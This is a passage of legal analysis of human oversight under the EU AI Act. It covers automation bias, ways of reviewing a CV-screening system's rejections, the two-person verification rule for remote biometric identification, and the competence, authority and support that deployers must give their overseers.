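A supplier would have a weak argument if it claimed that an interpretation tool is not appropriate because its scoring model is too complex for recruiters to interpret. Article 14(4) introduces the abilities it lists as a way of implementing the preceding paragraphs, including the requirement of effective oversight. If recruiters can't interpret the output, the more natural conclusion is that the supplier should simplify it.

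Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of Article 14, that the Act's mixture of legal traditions creates a further difficulty. Product safety law assumes that regulators can measure harm and compare it with an acceptable level, whereas fundamental rights law uses a proportionality assessment to protect the individual as much as possible. As a product failure rate, 400 mistakes in 10,000 applications might look tolerable, but it would be much harder to defend if 300 of those mistakes affected women returning from parental leave.

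### Awareness of automation bias, or its absence?

Article 14(4)(b) requires that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias, but not that they resist it. A recruiter could pass a quiz on automation bias, accept 380 of 400 wrong recommendations and still have the awareness that the provision literally requires.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the weak wording may reflect uncertainty in the research about what causes and reduces automation bias in high-risk uses of AI. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a simple notification requirement. They also object that the duty directs attention to the wrong remedies. Giving a recruiter 100 applications a day instead of 500 would probably make her less dependent on the system, although it would teach her nothing about automation bias. A warning on her screen would raise her awareness but might not change her decisions.

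The duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls on the supplier, which controls only some of the causes. The supplier designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the employer decides the workload, the training and whom to hold accountable for mistakes. Article 26, which covers the employer's duties, doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read it together with Article 14, so that the employer must also enable awareness as far as it controls the causes.

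The duty would be difficult to enforce because awareness is a state of mind and a single bad decision rarely shows automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists, who would review the conditions in which overseers worked, including the time stamps on their decisions. For example, a recruiter who accepted 90 rejections in three minutes would be hard to defend.

Even then, someone has to know which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier use a hiring example in which the provider treats a group's selection rate as unfair if it falls below 80% of the most successful group's rate. The employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is unfair by the provider's measure. The employer might reasonably disagree, since inviting one more woman would have removed the difference. The overseer has to apply EU non-discrimination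 law, which has relied less on such statistics. If she lets the result stand, it is hard to tell whether she trusted the system too much or made a defensible judgement.

Laux and Ruschemeier nevertheless argue that a provider must do more than supply the information. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so in their view the measures against automation bias have to work. They propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on how people interact with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. Providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep up with the evidence. The standards could include a checklist verified by psychologists or, more ambitiously, require tests of each oversight arrangement.

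Their reading of "effective" is persuasive, but it makes Article 14(4)(b) less important than their focus on it suggests. If recruiters using the system as instructed miss 380 of 400 errors, the stronger complaint is that the system fails Article 14(1). An authority would still need a panel to identify the 400 errors, but it wouldn't need to establish whether the recruiters missed them because of automation bias, boredom or a confusing screen.

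Laux and Ruschemeier go too far when they suggest that automation bias could count as evidence against the provider. If an employer gives one recruiter 500 applications a day, automation bias may well occur whatever the design. It would be fairer to ask whether the provider tested the screen at the workload stated in its instructions, and whether the employer kept to that workload.

They are right to want other biases included. A provider worried only about automation bias could cover the screen with warnings. Suppose, for illustration, that the warnings raise the number of wrongful rejections recruiters catch from 100 to 200 a month, but also raise the number of correct rejections they override from 76 to 380. Recruiters would then correct 100 more errors but make 304 more mistaken overrides. That may be acceptable if it only leads to some extra interviews, but less so if there are few interview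 places and the 304 applicants take them from better candidates.

The proposed reference to research would be hard to follow where the research is uncertain. A small supplier may not know which findings it must follow, and two experts could give it opposite advice. Testing gives a clearer answer. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that legislators or standards bodies would require such costly testing for all high-risk systems, but a supplier that sells the same screen to 200 employers could spread the cost across them.

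### The draft standard on human oversight

European standards bodies are drafting a technical standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. The contents list of the German standards institute's edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (DIN, 2026), shows the draft's topics but not its requirements.

One heading is "Awareness of automation bias" and the next is "Testing for automation bias". Judging by the headings, the drafters have gone further than Laux and Ruschemeier expected, but the headings don't specify who must test or what result would be good enough. Another heading, "Limitations on residual risk", comes under the measures that deployers carry out, which suggests a limit on how much risk a provider can leave to its customers.

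The draft groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. In the CV example, these would be reading a sample of rejected applications, responding to a sudden fall in scores, and watching the dashboard. The only heading about approving every output in advance is the one on remote biometric identification, for which Article 14(5) has a special rule.

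Other headings cover overload, how quickly a person must react, and what to do when real-time intervention is technically impossible. Disregarding, overriding and reversing an output have separate headings, as does the transition to a safe state. The draft also covers training material and the instructions for use. According to DIN's public abstract, the document is mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service. An employer that only uses a screening system is therefore not the main audience, and the system's supplier shouldn't expect recruitment-specific rules.

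DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. Its project page lists no later version. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems*, an article published in February 2026 by the German engineering association VDE, gives the oversight standard's number as EN 18229-1. That number now belongs to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft on logging. The draft is marked as not yet a European Standard and subject to change without notice.

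The draft oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, gives no presumption of conformity with Article 14. Only a finished standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal can do that. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that the first standard cited under the AI Act concerns quality management and gives a presumption only for Article 17. A supplier's claim that its software complies with prEN 18229-3 therefore doesn't establish that the software meets the Act.

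The standards bodies' process has also drawn criticism. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that industry interests may capture it. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission for more openness about it, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

CEN plans to publish the logging standard on 30 May 2027. If the oversight standard follows a similar timetable, suppliers of CV-screening systems would have about six months between its publication and 2 December 2027. That is little time to redesign and test a product, so a supplier would do better to start from Article 14 and adjust the details when the standard is final.

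## Deciding where people stand in the process and how many must check

Under Article 26(3), in the European Commission's May 2026 edition, deployers are free to decide how to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures a provider has indicated. The employer in the CV example could have a recruiter approve every rejection, review only the cases the software flags, monitor the software's output as a whole, or wait for applicants to complain.

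### Four ways to review 8,000 rejections

To compare these arrangements, suppose the software flags 1,000 of the 8,000 recommended rejections as uncertain, including 200 of the 400 wrong ones. Suppose also that under monitoring, the recruiter watches a dashboard and reads 1,000 randomly chosen rejected applications, and that under the complaints arrangement, 200 rejected applicants complain each month, 40 of whom the system wrongly rejected.

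| Arrangement | Wrong rejections within reach | When a correction can come | CVs to read each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every rejection | All 400 | Before the applicant hears | 8,000 |
| Review of flagged cases | 200 | Before the applicant hears | 1,000 |
| Monitoring with a random sample | About 50, plus faults that show in the statistics | Days or weeks after the rejection | 1,000 |
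| Review on complaint | 40 | After the rejection, perhaps after someone else has the job | 200 |

A recruiter can catch an error only if she sees the CV, and whether she notices it depends partly on how much time she has. In a 160-hour month, she has 72 seconds per CV if she reviews all 8,000 rejections, or nearly ten minutes if she reviews only the 1,000 that are flagged. Suppose 400 of the rejections are errors, and half of those are flagged. She would correct 100 errors if she reviewed every rejection and caught a quarter of the errors, or 120 if she reviewed only the flagged ones and caught 60%. The employer would have to measure both catch rates to know which arrangement is better.

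Long runs of similar decisions also tire people. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, cite experiments in which people became considerably worse at spotting impostors over a single long session. According to its subtitle, *Face matching in a long task* found that enforced rest and desk-switching could not maintain accuracy. Comparing faces is different from reading CVs, but a recruiter who approves 400 rejections a day does similarly repetitive work.

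Flagging has a weakness because it usually depends on the system's own uncertainty. An applicant who scores just below the cut-off gets a flag, but one whose two-column CV the software misread may get a very low score and no flag. To estimate how many wrong rejections the flags miss, the employer could read a random 350 of the 7,000 unflagged rejections. It should find about ten wrong ones, which would suggest that the flags miss about 200 each month. With so few found, though, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 100 to 370.

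Monitoring is best at catching faults that affect many applicants in the same way. The dashboard might show the next day that the system can't read a certain CV layout, but by then a day's rejections would have gone out. Article 26(5) will require deployers to monitor a high-risk system on the basis of its instructions for use, and to suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Even an employer that approves every rejection by hand will therefore have to monitor the system.

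Checking complaints takes the least review work per correction. In the example, the recruiter finds one wrong rejection for every five CVs she reads, compared with one in 20 under full approval. Complaints can also expose a fault that nobody thought to look for, as when several people with the same unusual job title write in. But most wrongly rejected applicants don't know that anything went wrong. Article 26(11) will require the employer to tell applicants that it uses the system, which should help, but they won't learn from this how the system treated anyone else.

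Article 22 of the GDPR narrows the choice further. It already restricts rejections that are sent before a recruiter has considered them, and most or all rejections would be sent that way under every arrangement except full approval. An employer that can't rely on an exception must therefore have a recruiter consider every rejection, and can use the flags only to decide which ones the recruiter should review more slowly.

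### Gates and switches

People use "in the loop" and "on the loop" too loosely to show which of these arrangements counts as oversight. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose defining the terms by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop, with a constitutive role, if the process can't produce a decision without her. She is on the loop, with a corrective role, if the process produces decisions by default but she can prevent, change or override them.

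The difference is clear when the recruiter is off sick. If every rejection needs her approval, 400 applicants a day hear nothing. If rejections go out at six o'clock unless she objects, those applicants are rejected without anyone having considered the decision. Baum and Laux regard this as a difference in kind, whereas an older and influential scale of automation levels puts the two designs on neighbouring steps, as though the second only gave the machine a little more authority.

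On this definition, a compulsory sign-off is a gate even if the recruiter has never refused to give it. An overseer who watches carefully and doesn't intervene has no effect on that day's rejections, but she still matters because she would have stopped a bad one.

Baum and Laux divide corrective roles by timing. A synchronous overseer can intervene before a particular decision takes effect, for example by approving every rejection or by reviewing flagged cases that are held until someone has checked them. An asynchronous overseer reviews logs or samples later, such as a random sample of last week's decisions, and corrects how the system will behave in future. An anticipatory overseer sets limits in advance and revises them as results come in, as when the head of recruitment decides that the system may not reject applicants for apprenticeships.

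Review after a complaint doesn't fit the scheme well. The recruiter reopens one applicant's rejection after it has taken effect, whereas Baum and Laux's asynchronous overseer influences only later decisions. This is a gap in the scheme, since Article 14(4)(d) expressly mentions reversing an output.

Their most consequential claim is that a human overseer under the Act stands outside the default chain of decisions. They draw this from their definition of an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor operations consciously and intervene where necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. Someone who has to act before the process can continue is part of the process. A recruiter who clicks "approve" 8,000 times a month without judging anything is in the loop but is not overseeing the system.

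They contrast this with Article 22 of the GDPR, whose wording concerns only whether a person took part in the decision. A good monitor under Article 14 may therefore protect people better than a perfunctory approver under Article 22. The contrast is fair to the wording of Article 22 but less fair to how it has been applied, because the data protection authorities and the Amsterdam court in the Uber case both required more than a symbolic human role.

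Moving the recruiter from gate to switch would not make her job easier. Baum and Laux cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", which argued that automation often leaves people with a harder task and less practice at it. A recruiter who no longer reads CVs routinely may be slow to notice when the system starts to misread them.

### Can approval count as oversight?

The wording of Article 14 also supports the opposite reading, that approving each decision can be a form of oversight. Article 14(4)(b) refers to systems that provide recommendations "for decisions to be taken by natural persons". It requires providers to help overseers stay aware of over-reliance, which is mainly a danger for people who use the output to decide. Article 14(4)(d) covers the power to disregard an output "in any particular situation", and someone who approves each decision can do that in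 every case. Article 14(3) lists kinds of oversight measure without specifying where in the process the overseer must be.

The best argument is Article 14(5), which requires oversight measures for remote biometric identification to ensure that nobody acts on a match until two people have confirmed it. This confirmation is a gate, and the legislators put it in the article on human oversight. A defender of Baum and Laux could reply that the paragraph introduces the check with the words "in addition", so it supplements ordinary oversight, but the oversight measures must still ensure that the check happens.

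Baum and Laux accept that the same person can be a gate for one process and a switch for another. If the process is the employer's rejection of an applicant, the recruiter who approves it is a gate. If it is the software's production of recommendations, she is a switch, because all 8,000 appear without her and she can override any of them. Article 14 is about overseeing the AI system, so the second description is at least as natural as the first. Baum and Laux say they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms, so their taxonomy can't settle which description applies under the Act.

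Approval can contribute to oversight but arguably can't be all of it. Article 14(4) also covers monitoring the system's operation, detecting anomalies and stopping the system. A recruiter who sees one CV at a time can't tell that scores for an entire group have fallen. She or a colleague also needs a monitoring dashboard and a stop control.

Baum and Laux reach a similar arrangement, although they allow one person to hold both roles. They warn that this creates conflicts of interest and makes automation bias more likely. They mainly propose adding a structurally independent overseer at a higher level, who reviews overall patterns. They also suggest showing the approver where her decisions differ from an independent benchmark. For the employer, this would mean having someone other than the recruiters read the random sample.

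### The two-person rule for remote biometric identification

Remote biometric identification means identifying people from a distance, without their active involvement, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. Article 14(5), in the European Commission's consolidated text, bars a deployer from acting on such an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule will take effect with the other Annex III duties and does not cover CV screening.

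Suppose a stadium operator is legally allowed to compare visitors' faces with a list of banned fans. If the system matches a man at the turnstile, the operator can't turn him away on that basis until two trained staff members have each compared the images and confirmed the match. If either disagrees, the operator can't act on the match.

A large exemption from the rule covers systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. The exemption depends on a law, so a police force can't make that judgement for itself. The rest of Article 14 still applies, but a false match in these areas can lead to arrest or deportation.

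Article 26(10) contains a narrower safeguard for police use of post-remote identification, which works on recorded material after the event. In the European Commission's May 2026 edition, which predates the Omnibus, law enforcement authorities may not rely solely on the output of such a system to take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person. The same paragraph requires police to document each use in the case file. In a targeted search for a suspect, they generally also need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours.

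Article 26(10) doesn't specify what must accompany the match. An officer who glances at two photographs and agrees with the software adds very little, and that would not be enough if courts follow their approach to "solely" in the GDPR. The danger is wrongful arrest. In the United States, police arrested Robert Williams for theft after software wrongly matched him to a surveillance photograph. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* attributes such failures partly to people not following effective procedures.

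### What a second checker adds

Suppose a checker wrongly confirms a false match with probability q = 0.3. If two checkers make errors independently, both confirm it with probability q² = 0.09. The second checker therefore catches 70% of the errors that the first let through.

Real checkers look at the same photographs and tend to make the same mistakes. The correlation ρ measures how closely their errors go together, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. It equals the amount by which the probability of a joint error exceeds q², divided by q(1−q). Rearranging gives:

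probability that both confirm = q² + ρq(1−q)

With ρ = 0.5, this is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195, or 19.5%, more than twice the 9% for independent checkers. With ρ = 1, it is 30%, so the second checker adds nothing.

Adding a second checker also means missing some true matches. If each checker confirms 90% of them, two independent checkers both confirm only 81%. Fewer are missed when the checkers' decisions are positively correlated. With ρ = 0.5, the same formula gives 85.5%.

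The rule's usefulness depends on how many of the system's matches are false. People on a watchlist are usually rare in a crowd, so only 100 of 1,000 alerts might be right, for example.

| Who checks | False matches confirmed, of 900 | True matches confirmed, of 100 | Share of confirmed matches that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 270 | 90 | 75% |
| Two independent checkers | 81 | 81 | 50% |
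| Two checkers, ρ = 0.5 | About 176 | About 86 | 67% |

Two independent checkers prevent 189 more false confirmations than one checker, but they also miss nine more true matches. That is a worthwhile trade-off if a match leads to an arrest. But half of the people they confirm are still the wrong people, which is a strong reason to require other evidence as well.

### How often do face checkers make mistakes?

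*Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports the most favourable figures for trained staff, with error rates below 30%. At the Sydney passport office, 30 officers compared volunteers standing in front of them with photographs on a screen. They accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs and rejected 6% of the valid ones. The conditions were easy in some respects, because the photographs were only days old and the researchers picked each "impostor" from a small and varied group of students.

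Officers did far worse when software chose the lookalikes. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, had a commercial system search more than a million Australian passport photographs and return the eight faces most similar to each applicant's. The researchers inserted an older photograph of the applicant into half of the lists. Participants had 18 seconds to pick it out or say it wasn't there. The 24 passport officers who used such software in their daily work were right 48.1% of the time, compared with 47.6% for 48 untrained people.

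Someone who always answered "not there" would have scored 50% without ever catching a fraud. The lists were hard because a search through a huge database finds strangers who look very much alike. Checkers under Article 14(5) will face the same problem, since any false match they see will be a face the software has confused with someone else's. An assumed error rate of 30% is therefore not obviously pessimistic.

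Half of the lists in the candidate-list test contained a match, whereas fraud in real work is rare, perhaps one passport application in 400 by one estimate. The researchers think detection may be worse in practice, because people are more likely to miss something they seldom see.

The results also suggest that a deployer that wants competent checkers would do better to test candidates on realistic faces than to count their years of experience. Among passport staff, accuracy was unrelated to length of service, and individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. Seven specialist examiners, who analyse suspicious cases in detail, scored 69.1%. They chose the wrong face less often than the other participants but overlooked the right one just as often. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that seven "super-recognisers", people with exceptional natural ability, scored 76% on the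 same kind of test, but the groups were so small that their lead over the examiners could be due to chance.

### Why the checks must be separate

A supervisor who signs whatever her colleague has signed repeats all his errors, so the correlation between their errors is 1 and the error rate stays at 30%. The word "separately" in Article 14(5) matters because a second checker is useful only to the extent that she might reach a different answer.

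Seeing a colleague's answer can influence even someone who does look at the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some volunteers saw each pair with a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or from another human. The researchers labelled each pair "same person" for some of these volunteers and "different people" for others. When the photographs showed different people, volunteers accepted them as the same person 25% of the time with the label "same person", 17% with "different people" and 19% without a label.

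The labels changed how much similarity volunteers required before calling two faces a match, but didn't make them any worse at telling faces apart. Computer and human labels had almost the same effect, with gaps of 8.7 and 8.3 percentage points, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a person. If a human's verdict sways people as much as a computer's, the second checker shouldn't see the first checker's answer before giving her own.

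The effect is modest, however. An 8-point gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08, which would raise the joint error in the earlier calculation from 9% to about 10.7%. A checker in a real office might defer more, to avoid contradicting a colleague and to clear a queue. Even so, most of the correlation between two checkers probably has other causes. A blurred image or a close resemblance misleads both, and both know that the system has declared a match.

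Long use of the same software could also lead checkers to make the same mistakes. Baum and Laux describe a hospital clinician whose sense of danger comes to depend on an early-warning system's predictions, so the system still influences her even when she overrides it. Two checkers who learned the job from the same system may both miss what it misses, even if they never speak to each other.

Telling people to ignore a verdict is a poor substitute for hiding it. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports that people in Fysh and Bindemann's experiment followed the on-screen labels even when instructed not to. Discussion between checkers also doesn't fully replace separate checks. Howard and colleagues cite research in which pairs working together beat individuals, but did no better than their stronger member or performed worse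 than independent errors would predict.

### Combining separate judgements

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) provides the strongest evidence for having people judge separately and combining their judgements afterwards. In the study, 184 people each rated 20 very difficult pairs of faces on a scale from "strongly the same" to "strongly different". The professionals had three months to complete the test. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that someone rates a random matching pair as more alike than a random non-matching pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

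The median forensic examiner scored 0.93 and the median student 0.68. Averaging the ratings of four examiners who had worked separately raised the median to 1.0. Averaging ten students' ratings gave 0.88, still below the median for a single examiner, so adding checkers doesn't make up for choosing weak ones.

One examiner averaged with the best algorithm also reached 1.0, compared with 0.96 for the algorithm alone, and did better than two examiners together. NIST, the US standards institute that led the study, said such a gain implies that people and algorithms use different strategies. In other words, their errors are less correlated than those of two people. NIST also noted that forensic laboratories did not then combine examiners and AI this way in real cases.

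These figures don't transfer directly to Article 14(5). Averaging lets a confident checker outweigh a doubtful one, while the Act requires both to confirm. Perfect scores on only 20 pairs are also limited evidence of accuracy. The algorithm and the examiner had not seen each other's answers, whereas a checker under the Act normally starts by seeing the system's match.

Hua and colleagues tested what happens when people do see the system's answer. Their 129 participants looked at pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds, gave an answer, saw a facial recognition verdict and then answered again. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time, but they sometimes overruled its correct verdicts and accepted wrong ones. The system's help raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below the system's own accuracy.

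Participants saw 774 wrong verdicts, six each, and in 138 cases they changed a correct answer to match the system's mistake. They did this 33% of the time when they had been guessing and 6.7% of the time when they had felt certain. So asking people for a provisional answer before they see the system's verdict, as a supplier of screening software might, doesn't fully protect that answer from the system's mistakes. The participants were members of the public who could not look at the faces again, so professionals with the images in front of them might do better.

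An organisation could hide the system's result from its checkers by mixing the matches with pairs that the system had rejected. Each checker would then rate every pair without knowing whether the system had matched it. This takes more of the checkers' time, but it brings the procedure closer to the one that worked for Phillips and colleagues.

The employer in the CV example doesn't have to use two recruiters, but it could require both to agree on a rejection. If each missed 75% of the wrong rejections and their misses were independent, 225 would get through each month instead of 300. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, about 263 would. If each also wrongly overrode 1% of the 7,600 correct rejections, the number overridden would rise from 76 to about 151. Two people would also have to read all 8,000 CVs. A second reader would probably do more good on the few hundred cases where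 a mistake would harm the applicant most, provided she reads the CV without seeing her colleague's decision.

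## Appointing overseers and giving them authority, time and support

Article 26(2) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's May 2026 edition, will require deployers to assign human oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Digital Omnibus left this wording unchanged. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, amends Articles 25 and 27 but not Article 26.

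Gaube and colleagues stress that oversight doesn't happen on its own, so somebody has to assign it explicitly. If an employer just expects its recruiters to monitor the software, each of them can assume that a colleague is doing it. Gaube and colleagues also worked through a hiring case and found a risk that responsibility would be unclear even between two formally designated overseers. The employer should therefore write down who does what, for instance that one overseer reads the flagged applications and the other checks the weekly figures.

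### The four requirements in a job description

The Act does not define competence, training, authority or support. Recital 91, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, adds that competence includes an adequate level of AI literacy. Beyond that, an employer has to work out from the task what the four terms require.

For a recruiter who reads CVs, competence mostly means knowing the jobs. She should recognise that "materials coordinator" can be another name for a warehouse supervisor, because the software may not. The overseer who monitors the dashboard needs to judge whether a fall in one group's scores is larger than chance would produce. The employer could appoint a different person for each task. In both cases, Article 26(2) is stricter than the general duty in Article 4, which does not oblige an employer to guarantee any individual's level of AI literacy.

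Training is a separate requirement, so 20 years in recruitment don't replace it. The job description should make it a condition of starting.

Authority means that the overseer can change a result without asking anyone. She needs it in the software as well as on paper. If the override button appears only when her manager logs in, she can merely suggest changes.

Support covers whatever else she needs to do the work. She needs time above all, but also access to the original CVs, a technician who answers when the scores look odd, and a manager who backs her decisions. Recital 91 mentions competence, training and authority but not support, so employers have the least guidance on support, which is probably the most expensive of the four.

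Vague wording makes all four easy to claim and hard to check, as these invented examples show.

| Requirement | Wording that adds little | Wording that someone can check |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | "HR experience" | "Has recruited for these jobs for two years and reached the agreed score on past CVs that a panel had judged" |
| Training | "Will receive training" | "Reviews no live applications before completing the training" |
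| Authority | "May raise concerns" | "May change any 'reject' to 'interview' without approval and may pause rejection emails" |
| Support | "Adequate resources" | "Reviews at most 90 CVs a day, with a named deputy and a technical contact" |

Article 26(3) leaves employers free to organise the work, so an employer can hire full-time overseers or give several recruiters the task for two hours a day. This freedom is for implementing the provider's oversight measures, so it more naturally covers how the employer implements them than whether it does. An employer might still argue that it can decide how much time to pay for, because the duty to appoint competent and supported people is "without prejudice" to this freedom. But an employer that allows 30 seconds per CV when the provider's instructions call for four minutes has left out most of the measure.

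### Whom not to appoint

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, warn about people whose other duties conflict with oversight. Their example is an HR manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the system's results. If the only way to correct it is to invite people who look less suitable, she cannot do both. In the CV example, a manager with a bonus for filling vacancies quickly would be a poor choice of overseer. So would the person who persuaded the board to buy the system, since every override counts as evidence against the purchase.

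Some people lack the standing to oversee an AI system. A temporary assistant whose contract depends on the head of recruitment is unlikely to tell her that the software she chose is misreading CVs. The head of recruitment has the authority but no time to open 400 applications a day. If the employer names her as the overseer but the assistant clicks through the applications, nobody who sees the cases has the authority to change them.

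Prejudice is harder to screen for. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. Such a person could pass every test of competence and have full authority, which would make the harm worse. An employer is unlikely to discover such prejudice at interview, so it needs to look for patterns in each overseer's decisions afterwards.

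### Putting the authority in writing

Experts can do little if they can only advise. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades based on each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

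A written authority for the CV-screening system should state:

- the names of the overseer and her deputy, and the decisions they cover
- which outputs she may disregard, override or reverse without approval, and how soon the change takes effect
- what she may pause or stop, for how long, and who may restart it
- whom she contacts about a fault she can't fix, and how quickly that person must respond
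- what protection she has if an override or a stop turns out to be a mistake.

The rule on restarting the system matters as much as the rule on stopping it. Suppose the overseer pauses all rejections because two-column CVs are getting low scores. If a manager with a backlog can restart the system five minutes later, the pause protects applicants for only those five minutes. The document could require a second person, outside the recruitment team, to confirm that somebody has found the fault before the system restarts.

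Article 26(2) doesn't mention penalties for overriding, so the employer has to protect overseers from them itself. Even when a recruiter is careful, a large share of her overrides can be mistakes. Suppose she catches 100 of the 400 wrong rejections and mistakenly overrides 76 of the 7,600 correct ones. She has left 99% of the correct rejections alone, yet 43% of her overrides are mistakes. A manager who looked only at her overrides would think her careless. If he disciplined her for the 76 mistakes, she could avoid further discipline by accepting every recommendation.

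The protection should therefore rule out dismissal, a worse appraisal or a lost bonus for an override made in good faith. It should also ensure that overseers aren't penalised for the time an override takes. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly. A bonus for clearing 500 applications a day does this even if no rule forbids overriding, because a recruiter who stops to read a doubtful CV loses money.

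The protection can't be absolute, since the employer must still act against a recruiter who discriminates. The employer can protect honest mistakes and still examine the pattern of a recruiter's decisions over several months, including the recommendations she accepted.

### Informing workers

Under Article 26(7), an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers that they will be subject to a high-risk system before putting it into service or using it at the workplace. In the CV example, the affected workers are mainly employees who apply for a transfer or promotion through the same system. Outside applicants are not yet workers, so the employer must inform them under Article 26(11) instead.

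The recruiters who oversee the system are arguably not "subject to" its use, because it scores only applicants. If the employer also buys an AI tool that rates recruiters on their speed and override decisions, they would be subject to its use. That tool would probably also be a high-risk system, because the employment entry in Annex III covers monitoring and evaluating workers' performance.

The paragraph creates a duty to inform, which is weaker than a duty to consult or obtain consent. The employer must follow EU and national procedures on informing workers where these apply, and Article 26(3) preserves any further obligations under national law. Involving the representatives early also has practical value, because they can negotiate the protection for overseers, and a recruiter may trust a promise of protection more if her union holds a signed copy.

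### Thirty seconds or four minutes

An employer can calculate in advance how much time overseers will need. Reading 8,000 recommended rejections a month at four minutes each takes 533 hours, which requires 3.3 full-time people working 160 hours a month. At 30 seconds each, it takes 67 hours, less than half of one person's working month.

The figure of 3.3 is too low in practice, because nobody can read CVs attentively for eight hours a day. A recruiter who reads for six hours gets through 90 CVs, so the 400 that arrive each day need 4.4 recruiters. The employer would have to assign five, and more to cover holidays and illness. Monitoring the dashboard and handling complaints would take additional time.

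A recruiter's reading speed limits what she can examine in each case. Suppose a CV has 800 words and she reads 240 words a minute. In four minutes she can read it once, with 40 seconds left to compare it with the job's requirements and record her decision. She could notice relevant experience under an unfamiliar job title, or see that the software had misread a column, but she would not have time to look at a portfolio or phone the applicant.

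In 30 seconds she can read 120 words, or 15% of the CV. She could look at the recommendation and the applicant's latest job, and perhaps check one stated reason, such as a missing forklift licence. If the second page shows that the rejection is wrong, she won't see it. Training and written authority can't make up for the lack of time.

The longer review is worth the money only if it catches enough additional errors. If recruiters caught 40 of the 400 wrong rejections in 30-second reviews and 200 in four-minute reviews, the extra 467 hours would let them find 160 more wrongly rejected applicants, with just under three hours of extra review for each one. At €30 an hour, that is about €88 per applicant. These catch rates are invented, so an employer would have to measure its own before comparing the cost of review with the cost of losing a good candidate.

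An employer that will pay for only 67 hours of review could use them to read 1,000 CVs for four minutes each. It could limit the system to about an eighth of its vacancies and have its staff handle the others as they did before it bought the software. That would give up most of the savings, so an employer may prefer to keep the 8,000 rejections and count a 30-second glance at each as a review.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

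Article 26(2) lists what an employer must provide. Sterz and colleagues instead ask what a person needs in order to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

An overseer has *causal power* if she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work doesn't give her this power, and neither does a process in which nobody acts on her decisions. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options.

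*Epistemic access* means that the overseer knows enough about her situation to recognise a risk, tell which action would reduce it and have some idea of what else that action would do. Her knowledge doesn't have to be perfect.

An overseer with *self-control* can decide on any of the actions open to her and follow through. She can lose this ability if she is exhausted or if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.

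Finally, an overseer has *fitting intentions* when she wants to reduce the risk while giving suitable weight to other interests. A recruiter who accepts everything because she wants to go home doesn't meet this condition, even if she has all the power and information she needs.

| Condition | Nearest requirement in Article 26(2) | How it could fail in the CV example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Authority | The email program ignores her override |
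| Epistemic access | Competence, training and, through time, support | She sees a score but has no time to read the CV |
| Self-control | Support, in part | She is reviewing her 400th CV of the day |
| Fitting intentions | None | Her bonus depends on how fast she clears the queue |

Sterz and colleagues link Article 26(2) only to epistemic access and causal power. They find self-control mainly in Article 14, which concerns the system's design. Reading "support" in Article 26(2) as covering self-control goes further than they do, but it is reasonable because the employer decides how long a recruiter works without a break.

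According to Sterz and colleagues, the condition of fitting intentions has little direct equivalent in the Act, because the law regulates actions and not motives. They suggest that the Act's penalties encourage compliance. However, those penalties mainly target companies and other organisations, so they affect a recruiter only through her employer, which may have created the bad incentive.

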